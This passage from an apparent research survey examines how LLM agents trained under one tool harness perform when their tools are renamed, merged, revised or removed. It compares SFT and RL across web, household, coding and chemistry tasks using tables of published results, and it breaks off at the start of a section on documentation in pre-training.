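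A variation on the two-tool example shows how these add up. Tool A always succeeds 60 percent of the time. An update raises tool B's success rate from 30 to 90 percent and also rewrites its description. The reference policy is neutral, so the best preference for B over A, measured as τ times the log odds, goes from −0.30 to +0.30. Before the update, the trained model picked B 10 percent of the time, a preference of 0.1 × log(0.1/0.9) = −0.22. The new description happens to make the model less likely to pick B, so it now does so only 5 percent of the time, a preference of −0.29.

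| Part of the error | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Target shift | −0.30 − 0.30 | −0.60 |
| Training residual | −0.22 − (−0.30) | +0.08 |
| Readout drift | −0.29 − (−0.22) | −0.07 |
| Total | −0.29 − 0.30 | −0.59 |

The parts can offset each other. Incomplete training helped here because the model had not fully learned to avoid B. In the experiment with reversed fields, the target shift was zero and the model's original mismatch was small, so readout drift caused nearly all the damage.

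The split works for tools that exist both before and after an update, such as renamed or revised ones. It doesn't apply directly to a new tool, because the model had no preference about that tool under the old harness, so one has to compare ceilings and mismatches instead.

### Adding batched clicks

H1 keeps H0's single clicks and adds every ordered pair of clicks (25 pairs on a page with five tiles). A perfect agent can then click all the tiles in three decisions instead of five, which raises the discounted value of success from 0.95⁴ = 0.81 to 0.95² = 0.90.

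The average ceiling over all tasks rose much less, from 0.438 to 0.450. The KL penalty probably offset some of the gain, because the untrained model spreads its probability over a longer menu, so the best policy has to move further from that model.

Mu and colleagues moved the H0 model to H1 without changing its weights. They then trained two copies of it for 1,024 more updates each, one under H0 and the other under H1.

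| Training of the H0 model | Tested under | Success | Return | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | H0 | 85.0% | 0.423 | 0.015 |
| No further training | H1 | 72.9% | 0.313 | 0.137 |
| More training under H0 | H0 | 83.4% | 0.423 | 0.015 |
| More training under H1 | H1 | 88.2% | 0.431 | 0.019 |
| More training under H1 | H0 | 78.3% | 0.386 | 0.051 |

The model's success rate at first fell by 12 points with the more efficient actions. The single clicks still worked exactly as before, so a model that ignored the pairs and otherwise behaved the same would have stayed at 85 percent. The model must have made worse choices, rather than showing the behavioral inertia that Liu and colleagues describe. It may have picked wrong pairs, or the longer menu may have disrupted its choice of single clicks. Mu and colleagues don't report how often it chose a pair, which would help distinguish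 these explanations.

Further training under H1 removed most of the mismatch and raised the model's success rate to 3 points above its original level and 5 points above that of the copy that had continued under H0. However, the model's success rate under H0 fell to 78.3 percent. A developer who retrains an agent for a new toolset may thus lose the option of going back to the old one.

The gain in return is only 0.008, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.001 to 0.014. That interval accounts for the choice of test tasks but not the randomness of training, and each copy had only one training run. A gain this small could plausibly disappear in a second run. The initial loss of 0.110 is far larger and much more certain.

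### When a rejected harness is worth training for

A developer who tests a new harness with an existing model would have rejected H1. To decide whether that is a mistake, one can compare the mismatch that remains after further training with a threshold:

T = ceiling of the new harness − the model's return under the old harness

Switching is worthwhile if the remaining mismatch is below T. For batched clicks, T was 0.027 and the final mismatch was 0.019. If T is zero or negative, training cannot make switching worthwhile, because mismatch is never negative.

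In the two-tool example, a good addition can fail this test at first. If the model had only the old tool before the update, its return was 0.600, so T is 0.836 − 0.600 = 0.236. A model that calls the new tool 10 percent of the time has a mismatch of 0.242, which is more than T, so it seems slightly worse off even though its success rate rose from 60 to 63 percent. Calling the new tool 12 percent of the time would be enough to raise the return above 0.600.

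There are 30 ways to move a model from one of the six harnesses to another. Without further training, 22 of these swaps lowered the return. In 13 of the 22, T was not positive, so Mu and colleagues trained models for only the remaining nine.

| Swap | Change in ceiling | Change in return before further training | Change in return after further training | Change in success after further training |
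|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 to H5 | +0.068 | −0.054 | +0.085 | +9.0 points |
| H0 to H5 | +0.081 | −0.004 | +0.085 | +8.7 |
| H3 to H1 | +0.078 | −0.040 | +0.083 | +11.7 |
| H4 to H1 | +0.075 | −0.040 | +0.071 | +12.6 |
| H2 to H5 | +0.038 | −0.018 | +0.045 | −0.5 |
| H1 to H2 | +0.030 | −0.055 | +0.042 | +9.8 |
| H0 to H1 | +0.012 | −0.110 | +0.008 | +3.1 |
| H4 to H3 | −0.003 | −0.004 | −0.001 | +0.1 |
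| H1 to H0 | −0.012 | −0.060 | −0.002 | −2.5 |

All seven swaps that raised the ceiling produced gains after further training, and the two that lowered it did not. The initial loss was a poor predictor of the final gain. The swaps from H0 to H5 and from H4 to H3 both started with a loss of 0.004, but one ended with the joint-largest gain and the other with none.

Still, the quick test gave the right answer in 15 of the 22 cases, counting the 13 where no training could have helped. The comparison is also not quite fair to the old harnesses because, except for the swaps from H0 to H1 and to H5, Mu and colleagues compare a model that had extra training with one that didn't. This probably matters little, since extra training under H0 barely changed the return, but nobody checked its effect under the other harnesses.

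The ceiling also depends on more than the quality of the tools. H5 has the same actions as H0, but its ceiling is 0.081 higher because its better instructions improve the reference policy. By the table's numbers, adding the optional verify tool to H0 lowered the ceiling by about 0.066. A model could ignore that tool and earn the same rewards as before, so the drop must come from the KL penalty. With a weaker penalty, some of these rankings might change. For the move from H2 to H5, the return rose by 0.045 but success fell slightly, so a developer who cares only about success would have gained nothing.

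Mu and colleagues could accurately predict the gains from the extra training before doing it. Their prediction was T minus the mismatch of a model trained from the start under the new harness. Across the eight swaps where they recorded a prediction in advance, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the actual gains. The initial change in return had a correlation of only 0.17. But the prediction requires the exact ceiling and a model already trained under the new harness, so it doesn't spare a developer that training.

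### Coding agents, where nobody knows the best policy

The exact calculations require a short list of possible actions and a complete map of every task. A coding agent can write any command, so it has neither. Even in the web tasks, where the best policy is known, Mu and colleagues needed about 42,500 model calls per task to estimate the mismatch accurately from sampled actions.

They nevertheless tried a rough version on coding agents. They ran Qwen3.5-9B, without further training, under five existing harnesses on the 39 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench Lite. Its success rate ranged from 47.9 to 64.1 percent across the harnesses. They used a stronger OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-luna, as a stand-in for the best policy. At each step of recorded attempts, they sampled both models' next actions, sorted them into 13 categories such as inspecting files or running commands, and estimated a ceiling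 and a mismatch from the differences.

| Harness | Estimated ceiling | Estimated mismatch | Ceiling − mismatch | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminus-2 | 0.431 | 0.134 | 0.297 | 64.1% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 0.631 | 0.335 | 0.296 | 59.8% |
| DeepSeek Harness | 0.590 | 0.382 | 0.208 | 54.7% |
| Pi coding-agent | 0.383 | 0.206 | 0.177 | 51.3% |
| DeepAgents | 0.261 | 0.429 | −0.168 | 47.9% |

Subtracting the estimated mismatch from the estimated ceiling put all five harnesses in the right order, which neither estimate did alone. This is weaker support than it seems, because the model served as its own reference policy in this experiment, so the true ceiling minus the true mismatch equals its success rate by definition. The experiment could therefore test only whether the estimates were good enough, and their values were far off. DeepAgents got −0.168, which is impossible for a success rate.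 The top two harnesses differ by 0.001, and the estimates come from only three tasks.

The stronger model isn't the best policy either, so a weaker model that acts differently isn't necessarily making a mistake. The stronger model may plan more often because it is better at planning, for instance, while the weaker model does better by inspecting more files. Mu and colleagues also didn't train the model under any of these harnesses, so the experiment doesn't test whether training makes a coding agent's preferences specific to its harness.

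There is some evidence against a strong effect of that kind. Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, trained Qwen3-8B on attempts made under four coding harnesses and tested it on 500 real software problems. They compared how often the model searched, edited and ran tests, using a measure that is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for completely different ones. Changing the harness moved the distribution by at least 0.17, far more than RL did (at most 0.003).

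However, this model solved only 2 to 9 percent of the problems, depending on the harness, and RL raised its average success by less than one point. It may have learned too little to acquire new habits. The small web agent's training, by contrast, covered every action in every situation. A commercial coding agent probably falls between the two.

*Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) reports a larger effect for a coding model with 9 billion parameters. During RL, a second model kept improving the tools and the small programs that ran automatically alongside them. Removing these additions after training lowered the agent's score by up to 7.7 points. The additions may have been useful to any model, so that removing them lowered the best score the agent could reach, or the agent may have grown dependent on them, so that removing them increased the mismatch with its training. Training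 the agent further without them would help to separate these explanations, because it could recover only the loss due to mismatch.

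## Familiar names and better shortcuts: imitation and reinforcement learning compared

Mu and colleagues trained their web agents only with RL. Many other agents learn to use tools by SFT, which may give them different habits. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, which includes the test with the distance calculator renamed to `Tool_a2fb`. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by SFT and another by GRPO, with the same 12 tools, and then changed the tools.

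The tasks are questions about places in Beijing, such as how far apart two places are or what a ticket costs. Each tool turns one piece of information into another. `search_map_coordinates` turns a name into coordinates, `find_contact_at_coords` turns coordinates into a phone number, and `caller_id_lookup` turns a phone number into a name. An agent therefore needs two calls to get from a place's name to its phone number, and the longest tasks take six. Lv and colleagues replaced the names and phone numbers with random strings so that the model couldn't answer from memory. They also used different places for the 6,050 training tasks and the 880 test tasks.

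Every call in the SFT recordings succeeded. During RL, a failed call returned only a basic error code. The reward depended mostly on the final answer, and a fifth of it was for correct formatting.

The table shows each model's accuracy at the end of training. Except in the first and last rows, the figures are averages over three tests that each changed a different tool.

| Change to the tools | Untrained | SFT | RL |
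|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 82% | 91% |
| Familiar name, new meaning | 21% | 50% | 69% |
| Random name | 22% | 65% | 86% |
| Shortcut added | 29% | 81% | 90% |
| Tool fails, error names a replacement | 23% | 57% | 89% |
| Tool fails, error names no replacement | 22% | 55% | 68% |
| Dependencies reversed | 20% | 40% | 44% |

The RL model did better throughout, but it started 9 points ahead. Many of the 880 tasks don't need the changed tool, so the drops understate how often a model failed on the tasks that do.

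### Old names with new descriptions

In the first test, the researchers kept the name `get_adult_cost_by_name` but now described the tool as only calculating a service fee. They added a new tool, `fetch_grownup_price_using_name`, that gave the ticket price. A model that chooses by description should switch to the new tool. They made the same changes for the distance calculator and the coordinate search.

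| Calls to the tool with the familiar name | Untrained | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance calculator | 7.9% | 22.0% | 6.4% |
| Coordinate search | 1.7% | 7.6% | 0.1% |
| Ticket price | 1.6% | 23.4% | 4.8% |

SFT created a strong preference for the familiar names. RL left the average at 3.7 percent, although calls to the old ticket-price tool tripled. The untrained model's figures may be low partly because it often fails before reaching the step that needs the tool. The comparison between the two trained models doesn't have this problem.

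In the coordinate test, the RL model almost never called the old, forbidden tool, but its accuracy still fell from 91 to 74 percent. It also made fewer calls than usual, so it may have skipped the search without finding the replacement.

A call to the old tool doesn't always mean that the model ignored the description. In one failed attempt, the distance calculator now returned a fixed distance between Beijing and Shanghai for testing the connection, according to its description. The model wrote that it would use this fixed distance, called the tool, and gave the result as its answer.

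### Random and slightly altered names

When tools have random names, a model has only the descriptions to go by. The RL model kept 94 percent of its normal accuracy, the SFT model kept 79 percent, and the untrained model kept 76 percent. SFT therefore probably didn't cause this weakness, but it failed to remove it, whereas RL largely removed it.

Small changes to a name had uneven effects. Renaming two tools to `search_for_map_coordinates` and `calculate_the_distance_by_coords` lowered the SFT model's score by less than a point each. Renaming the ticket-price tool to `get_1_adult_cost_by_name` lowered its score by 15 points and made 17 percent of its calls invalid. The RL model lost less than a point on that tool.

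*What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT?* (2026) reports the same habit on a simulated shopping site. When the researchers renamed the action "click" to "press", an SFT-trained agent kept writing "click", even after error messages that listed the valid actions. Untrained agents almost never used the old names.

### Shortcuts, redirections and reversed dependencies

Another test added three shortcut tools, each of which does the work of two existing tools. For instance, `get_tel_by_name` finds a phone number from a name in one call. Only 0.5 to 1.1 percent of the SFT model's calls went to these shortcuts. The model still solved 81 percent of the tasks because the old sequence of calls still worked, but it saved no calls. This is a mild form of behavioral inertia, in which the model wastes effort.

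The shortcuts made up 4 to 15 percent of the RL model's calls. The best one shortened the average task from 2.68 to 2.49 calls, while the phone-number shortcut did not shorten it. Lv and colleagues take this as a sign that RL helps a model adopt efficient tools. However, the untrained model used two of the three shortcuts more than the RL model did, in one case for 28 percent of its calls, so RL may just have suppressed this tendency less than SFT did. We also don't know how many tasks each shortcut could have shortened, so we can't tell how close these shares are to ideal.

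The gap between the methods was widest when a tool failed and the error message named a replacement. The RL model followed the advice and kept 98 percent of its normal accuracy, compared with 70 percent for the SFT model. Lv and colleagues also scored how quickly the models adapted:

adaptation score = exp(−(n − 1))

Here n is the number of failed calls to the old tool, so a model that switches after one failure scores 1. The RL model scored 0.99 to 1.00 on the three tools and the SFT model 0.12 to 0.32. The SFT model probably carried on as if the failed call had worked, and the researchers probably scored that as a failure to adapt. Repeatedly retrying the broken tool would also lower the score, but the model made hardly any more calls than usual (2.90 per task instead of 2.88).

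Some of its transcripts fit this explanation. In a related test, the SFT model received an error message with an instruction to set a parameter called "mode" to 3. The model took this to mean that one of the two places was now the "main point" and looked up an unrelated phone number. The RL model changed the parameter and tried again.

The RL model was much weaker when the error message didn't name a replacement and it had to find a suitable tool in the list. Its accuracy fell to 68 percent. More training lowered its adaptation score for the ticket-price tool, from 0.58 before training to 0.38 at step 80 and 0.15 at step 280. Both trained models also did badly when a tool returned an empty result with no error message.

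Neither method prepared the model for reversed dependencies. In training, a name led to coordinates, coordinates to a phone number, and a phone number back to a name. The test reversed these links, so a name now led to a phone number, for example. The new descriptions gave the new order, but both models often followed the old one, and each kept only 48 percent of its normal accuracy.

### Robustness over the course of training

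Lv and colleagues conclude that robustness declines as training goes on, but their detailed results only partly support this. For each model, the table shows how much of its accuracy with the original tools remained after a change. Where there were three tests, the figure is an average over the three tools.

| Change | Untrained | SFT, step 200 | SFT, step 800 | RL, step 40 | RL, step 280 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
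| Familiar name, new meaning | 71% | 53% | 61% | 89% | 75% |
| Random name | 76% | 74% | 79% | 98% | 94% |
| Error names a replacement | 79% | 66% | 70% | 93% | 98% |
| Dependencies reversed | 69% | 26% | 48% | 69% | 48% |

The SFT model had lost most of its robustness by step 200, the first checkpoint, and then recovered some of it. The RL model's relative robustness fell on three of the four tests, but its accuracy rose on all four because it was getting better at the tasks in general. Stopping RL early to preserve robustness would therefore have produced a worse agent, even on the changed tools.

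These are single training runs, and some of the changes look erratic. With reversed dependencies, for example, the SFT model's accuracy stayed between 13 and 17 percent up to step 600 and then jumped to 40 percent.

### Why the methods differ

According to Lv and colleagues, SFT ties a model's choices to tool names and to recorded sequences of calls. In the recordings, every call succeeds and the next step follows as planned, so the model can learn to continue without reading the results. In RL, a model that ignores an error usually loses the reward, so it has to read the results.

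The experiment measured the accuracies and the calls to old tools, but it didn't vary only the feedback, so the explanation is a hypothesis. The SFT run also used a learning rate 30 times as high as the RL run's, and its training data contained no errors.

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) provides good support for the part about names. The researchers used SFT to train a model on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, with the moves always called up, down, left and right. The model succeeded 98 percent of the time with those names, but never when the instructions renamed the moves to numbers or letters. The researchers then built a fake version of the game, in which the instructions gave the new names but the program accepted only the old ones, and the model succeeded 93 percent of the time. It could still solve the puzzle, but it was ignoring the part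 of the prompt that had never changed in training.

SFT doesn't necessarily work this way. When Lin and colleagues used different names for the moves in each training example, the SFT model succeeded 84 to 92 percent of the time with unseen names, compared with 55 to 76 percent for a model trained by RL.

RL may also be more robust because it changes the model less. Shenfeld and colleagues found that a model forgets more the further its behavior moves from the original, and that SFT can move it arbitrarily far. This would explain the results on redirection, since the untrained model already followed the advice in error messages (adaptation scores of 0.99, 1.00 and 0.72) and RL could have preserved an ability that SFT destroyed. But less forgetting doesn't explain why RL made the model better with random names. In *Retaining by Doing* (2025), the correlation between distance from the original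 model and forgetting was only 0.52, which leaves most of the variation in forgetting unexplained.

The amount of training data matters too. RL makes several attempts at each task, while SFT often uses one recording. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models on math problems and gave SFT as many attempts as RL, including wrong ones. SFT then did about as well as RL on other kinds of reasoning. Nobody has repeated Lv and colleagues' tool tests with the number of attempts matched in this way.

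Models trained with RL can also lose accuracy when their tools are presented differently, as *One Task, Many Interfaces* (2026) found for models trained with GRPO to call tools. Training two models to behave consistently across different presentations raised their accuracy under these changes by 15.5 and 4.3 points over GRPO.

### Adding altered examples to SFT

Lv and colleagues tried to fix SFT by changing its data, a method they call Perturbation-Augmented Fine-Tuning (PAFT). They kept 70 percent of the recordings as they were and altered the other 30 percent in three ways:

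- **Feedback changes** insert an unexpected result, such as a message that a tool is obsolete, followed by a corrected call.
- **Impossible tasks** contain a fatal error with no alternative tool, followed by a refusal to answer.
- **Name changes** reword the names and descriptions of tools.

The researchers tested the method on the forbidden familiar name, the redirection to another tool, the reversed dependencies, and tasks that had become impossible. The first three columns show the change in accuracy relative to the original tools, and the last shows how often the model correctly refused.

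| Training data, after 800 steps | Familiar name | Redirection | Reversed dependencies | Correct refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | −50.4% | −45.3% | −28.0% | 0.2% |
| Feedback changes only | −30.1% | −3.2% | −27.0% | 1.7% |
| Impossible tasks only | −38.9% | −36.5% | −31.7% | 99.2% |
| Name changes only | −14.9% | −34.2% | −10.6% | 2.1% |
| All three, 20% altered | −6.9% | −7.7% | −15.8% | 90.4% |
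| All three, 30% altered | −4.1% | −5.3% | −9.8% | 99.6% |
| All three, 40% altered | −5.3% | −7.8% | −11.1% | 96.4% |

Each kind of example mainly fixed the failure it resembled. Feedback changes nearly eliminated the loss from redirection but taught the model almost nothing about refusing. The model kept nearly all its accuracy on solvable tasks, so it hadn't just learned to refuse everything. The differences between 20, 30 and 40 percent are small enough that a second training run might change their order.

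These results make it hard to blame SFT itself. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) blamed it after a card-game experiment in which SFT on recordings that included errors didn't help models handle new rules. Lin and colleagues reproduced the failure but found that varying the rules during training largely fixed it. The training data apparently have to vary in whatever will change later, and mistakes made under fixed rules don't teach a model to read the rules.

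PAFT probably looks better in the table than it is. Its altered examples include redirections and reworded names, which are close to what the tests measure, although Lv and colleagues didn't use the test cases to generate them. The figures for the familiar name match the detailed results for only one tool, the ticket price. The RL model lost 30 percent of its accuracy on that tool, so SFT with altered examples seems to have done better than ordinary RL. The other columns are harder to interpret because their baselines don't match the detailed results. For example, the ordinary SFT model lost 52 percent of its accuracy to reversed dependencies in the detailed results, but only 28 percent in the table.

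The sandbox is less of a concern, because Lv and colleagues saw similar patterns after replacing the distance calculator with a real driving-distance service and retraining both models, although the other tools were still simulated.

### A later test with unseen tools

In *ToolCompass*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested PAFT on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent operates simulated apps. They trained Qwen3.5-4B without two of the apps, Amazon and Gmail, and tested it on tasks with and without them. They also used FTRL, a set of questions that an agent answers by calling tools, and held out the tools for five subjects.

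| Test | GRPO | GRPO with PAFT's changes |
|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, seen tools | 58.33% | 60.12% |
| AppWorld, unseen tools | 56.83% | 51.56% |
| FTRL, seen tools | 34.82 | 36.47 |
| FTRL, unseen tools | 60.40 | 57.84 |

The FTRL figures are scores out of 100 that combine the share of questions solved with the number of calls needed. On both benchmarks, PAFT's changes helped slightly with seen tools and hurt with unseen ones. The loss on AppWorld was 22 of 417 tasks. The FTRL result for unseen tools comes from only 32 questions, so it adds little evidence.

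Fang and colleagues added the altered examples to GRPO instead of SFT, so this isn't a test of PAFT as designed. An RL agent already meets errors in its own attempts, so it may have had less to gain from the altered examples. The tasks also differ. In the Beijing sandbox, a renamed tool still does a job that the model has practiced. An agent new to Gmail has to work out what the app's functions do and how to combine them, and learning to ignore a tool's name doesn't teach it to do that.

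## Agents whose tools are revised or removed after training

Lv and colleagues changed a few tools at a time, but a new software release can change every tool at once. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* tests such a complete change on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it on a table. The agent has 13 tools for moving around and handling objects, and at most 50 turns per task. The researchers wrote three versions of the toolset.

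| Version | What changed | Call that moves the agent to a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Original 13 tools | `Go(receptacle="drawer 1")` |
| 1.1 | New names for tools and parameters | `NavigateTo(destination="drawer 1")` |
| 2.0 | The 13 tools merged into five | `ReceptacleControl(action="navigate_to", target="drawer 1")` |

The agent can do the same things in every version, and the tool descriptions always match the current version. A call in an outdated format fails with the message "Invalid tool format".

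The harness also gave the agent one of three levels of support. With low support, the agent had a one-line description of each tool. Medium support also listed, after every step, the tools that would work at that moment. High support added a reminder of what the agent was carrying and longer descriptions that explained when each tool works. The list of working tools comes from the simulator, which tracks the state of the whole house, so few real deployments could offer it.

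### Success before and after the revision

The researchers trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, on version 1.0. They used either GRPO or GiGPO, a variant that also scores individual steps by comparing attempts that reached the same situation. The table shows how often the larger model succeeded on 274 test tasks when given the same level of support as in training.

| Support | Training | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 |
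|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | None | 7.4% | 7.9% | 13.5% |
| Low | GRPO | 55.6% | 54.3% | 2.7% |
| Low | GiGPO | 81.0% | 74.9% | 33.2% |
| Medium | None | 16.1% | 30.3% | 26.6% |
| Medium | GRPO | 76.2% | 78.2% | 63.6% |
| Medium | GiGPO | 83.0% | 83.0% | 37.8% |
| High | None | 29.0% | 26.3% | 35.8% |
| High | GRPO | 77.9% | 74.8% | 53.0% |
| High | GiGPO | 86.9% | 82.5% | 69.6% |

Training usually still helped after the revision. Across both models, the trained agents beat the untrained ones in all 12 comparisons on version 1.1 and in 10 of 12 on version 2.0. The clear exception is the larger model trained by GRPO with low support, which fell to 2.7 percent on version 2.0, compared with 13.5 percent without training. The smaller model with the same training and support roughly tied with its untrained version.

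Both untrained models did better with version 2.0 than with version 1.0 at every level of support, so version 2.0 isn't harder in itself. The trained agents' losses probably come from habits they learned on version 1.0. In Mu and colleagues' terms, the mismatch rose and the ceiling probably did not fall.

The larger model lost at most 6 points when tools were renamed in version 1.1, but the success rate of the smaller model, trained by GRPO with low support, fell from 56.0 to 19.7 percent. Averages can also hide a failure with a single tool. When the larger model was trained by GiGPO with low support, its success at examining objects under a lamp dropped from 75 to 22 percent, while its results on the other five kinds of task barely changed. The agent switches on the lamp with a tool that had been renamed from `Use` to `Activate`.

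More support generally made the agents more robust, but not always. On version 2.0, the larger model trained by GRPO did better with medium support than high support. With medium support, GiGPO produced a better agent than GRPO on version 1.0 but a much worse one on version 2.0. Each figure averages three runs, but these appear to be repeated tests of one trained agent, so retraining might change some of these rankings.

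### Invented tool names

After GiGPO training, 81 percent of the larger model's calls on version 2.0 were invalid with low support, and 75 percent with medium support. In the researchers' examples, the agents write calls such as `GoToLocation("shelf 1")` and `navigate_to("countertop 1")`, which don't exist in any version, instead of repeating the old name, `Go`. In version 2.0, `navigate_to` is a value of the "action" parameter, so the agent seems to have used part of the new description while still treating every action as a separate tool.

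With high support, only 4 percent of calls were invalid, but about 35 percent of the valid ones were impossible at that moment, as when an agent tries to take an object out of a closed drawer. This agent had learned to write the new calls but made more mistakes about when to use them.

It isn't clear which part of the support protects an agent. A narrower test used WebShop, a simulated online shop, where the revision split a general `Click` tool into five specialized ones. Both levels of support had the same tool descriptions, but the higher one added a line showing which product options the agent had already selected. After GiGPO training, the revision reduced success from 54.7 to 33.5 percent without that line and only from 65.3 to 61.9 percent with it. The line doesn't explain how to write a call, so better descriptions can't be the whole explanation. An agent with less to keep track of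 may recover more easily from a failed call.

Support added after training helps much less. After the larger model was trained by GRPO with low support, switching it to high support left its success on version 1.0 at 55 percent. The same switch raised the untrained model's success from 7 to 29 percent, so the trained agent had apparently learned to work without the extra information and kept doing so. For the smaller model trained by GiGPO, another 100 training steps with high support, a fifth of the original number, raised success from 67.6 to 75.9 percent, compared with 82.1 percent for an agent that had high support from the start.

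### Taking tools away from a coding agent

The coding agent in *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* lost up to 7.7 points when the researchers removed the additions that a second model had made to its harness during RL. By the end of this training, called HarnessAdapt-RL, the agent had eight added tools, including a file editor and a tool that prepares the final code change and runs related tests. It also had five hooks, small programs that send it reminders. Comparing it with an agent that never had these additions helps to explain the loss. That agent started from the same model and received similar written advice during training, but had only a command line. The table shows the percentage of real software problems that each agent solved in three collections from the SWE-bench family.

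| Training | Test | Verified | Multilingual | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With added tools | With added tools | 57.6% | 37.3% | 39.7% |
| With added tools | Command line only | 52.8% | 29.6% | 35.0% |
| Command line only | With added tools | 54.2% | 33.3% | 36.9% |
| Command line only | Command line only | 52.2% | 28.0% | 34.6% |

Even without the tools and hooks, the first agent did at least as well as the agent that had never had them, scoring 0.7 points higher over all 1,442 tasks (95 percent confidence interval −0.9 to +2.3). The second agent gained 2.0 to 5.3 points when it first received the tools, so much of the 7.7-point drop is the loss of useful help. Over all tasks, the first agent gained 2.5 points more from the tools than the second agent did, which suggests that the rest of the drop reflects greater skill with them rather than a harmful habit.

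The researchers trained each agent only once and don't report how often it called the missing tools. They also removed the tools and hooks together. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) removed parts of a harness separately and found that tools and written lessons mattered most, while rules that blocked or checked the model's actions mostly made no clear difference.

Some kinds of help can leave an agent worse off when they are removed. In another run of the HarnessAdapt-RL study, the written advice named the file, the function and the exact change to make. The agent solved more training tasks, and its attempts were 41 percent shorter than under ordinary GRPO, probably because it no longer had to find the faulty code. Without the advice, it solved an average of 32.7 percent of problems across the three collections, compared with 38.3 percent for an agent whose advice had covered only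 the general repair strategy. A tool that found the faulty code and specified the change might have a similar effect.

### Imitating runs that used missing tools

The coding agent learned by RL, but Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026) found a much worse outcome in *Harness-Zero*, where a model learned by imitation. The task was to work out which starting chemicals would produce a given molecule. Qwen3.5-9B solved 12 percent of 100 test tasks with only a command line, and 38 percent with a harness that added chemistry tools, instructions and automatic checks.

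The researchers then used SFT to train copies of the model on 500 recorded attempts each and tested the copies with only the command line available. The recordings came from either the model itself or a stronger one, GPT-5.6 Sol, except for the corrected recordings in the last row.

| Recordings used for training | Successful recordings | Success after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 12% |
| The model's own, with the special harness | 39.4% | 12% |
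| GPT-5.6 Sol's, with the special harness | 62.0% | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol's, with only the command line | 52.0% | 12% |
| The model's own, with steps corrected | 59.4% | 30% |

The model that fell to 3 percent kept trying to call the missing tools and often ran out of turns. GPT-5.6 Sol's recordings contained more successes with the special harness than without it, but training on the recordings made with the harness produced a worse model. Chance in the test probably doesn't explain a difference of nine tasks in 100, but each result comes from one training run.

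The missing tools are a weaker explanation for the model that stayed at 12 percent after training on its own recordings. Training it on GPT-5.6 Sol's recordings without the special tools didn't help either, and training it on its own successful runs without them raised its success only to 14 percent. Ye and colleagues also don't report that this model called missing tools. It may have gained nothing because it had little to learn from its own recordings.

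We can't attribute the contrast with the coding agent to RL alone. Both agents had a command line throughout training, but the coding tools mostly did things the agent could also do with ordinary commands. One of the chemistry tools contained a library of known reactions, which is harder to replace.

To make the corrected recordings, GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed each step the model proposed, using guidance derived from the special harness, and rewrote poor steps as ordinary commands. For example, a rewritten step could run a short script to do the same check as the missing molecule checker. The trained model learned several of these routines. On 73 test tasks, the untrained model had converted molecules to a standard notation only when it had the special harness, but the trained model did so without the harness on all 73. Review without the guidance gave only 11 percent success.

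*EvoIn* (2026) uses a related approach, rewriting recordings to remove references to the extra harness before supervised fine-tuning. *Harness Annealing* (2026) trains a model to take over specific jobs from the harness and reports better results when little harness support remains.

### How revised and removed tools fail

After a tool is revised, an agent that writes a wrong name or argument can recover by rewriting the call. If the agent's expectations about the tool are out of date, the call may succeed but give a misleading result, as with the distance calculator in the Beijing tests that returned a fixed distance. This mistake uses few turns, but the agent may never notice it.

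After a tool is removed, no version of the call will work, so every retry wastes a turn. Suppose a task needs ten successful calls and the limit is 50 turns. If 81 percent of calls are invalid, as in the household test with low support, the agent needs 10/0.19, or about 53 turns on average, and will often run out. With high support, about 62 percent of calls were both valid and possible, which gives about 16 turns. These estimates are simplified, because a stuck agent makes many more calls than a successful one, which raises the share of invalid calls.

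By this measure, version 2.0 was close to a removal, because all the old names were gone and the error message didn't include a replacement. In WebShop, the agent with less support used 10.6 of a maximum 15 turns per task after the revision, instead of 5.0.

A model can also repeat calls when no tool is missing. Ye and colleagues trained models on recordings of GPT-5.6 Sol using the command line for two other kinds of task. These models repeated the same command at least five times in 13 percent of attempts at spreadsheet tasks and 21 percent of attempts in AppWorld. The researchers suggest that a strong model's recordings rarely contain the errors a weaker model will make, so the weaker model doesn't learn how to recover from them.

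### Developers' advice on trained-in tools

OpenAI trains its coding models to edit files with a tool called `apply_patch`. The model writes a patch that lists the lines to add and remove and locates them by the surrounding lines. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex Models in Third-Party Harnesses*, compares this with the common alternative, in which the model gives a tool the exact old text and its replacement. One patch can change several files, while replacement tools need a separate call for each.

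OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide* advises developers to adopt the company's own implementation of `apply_patch` and calls such updates "a major lever for getting the most performance". According to a passage Vaughan quotes from the guide, "the model has been trained to excel at this diff format". For the earlier GPT-5-Codex, OpenAI (2025) recommended offering only a terminal and `apply_patch`. The company's reference page for `apply_patch` also tells developers to keep it in the tool list on later requests so that the model can continue editing.

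This is a company's advice about its own product, and these passages include no measurements of how much worse a substitute would be. The same is true of Anthropic's recommendation to use the text editor its models were trained with.

The advice is plausible, since a substitute editor, like version 2.0 of the household tools, does the same job through a different call. In the closest measurement, the agent trained with HarnessAdapt-RL's tools gained 2.5 points more from them than the agent trained without them. That result comes from a small model and one training run per agent. A direct test would give one of OpenAI's coding models both kinds of editor on the same tasks and compare its failed edits and success rate with each.

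## Documentation repeated in training, and popular code libraries

In the cases so far, models learned their habits by using tools. But pre-training text also contains manuals, tutorials and example code, so a model might come to prefer a tool it has only seen described. Blankenstein and colleagues tested this by training a model further on documents about a single online service, after measuring which services a range of models prefer without such training.

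### Preferences among interchangeable services

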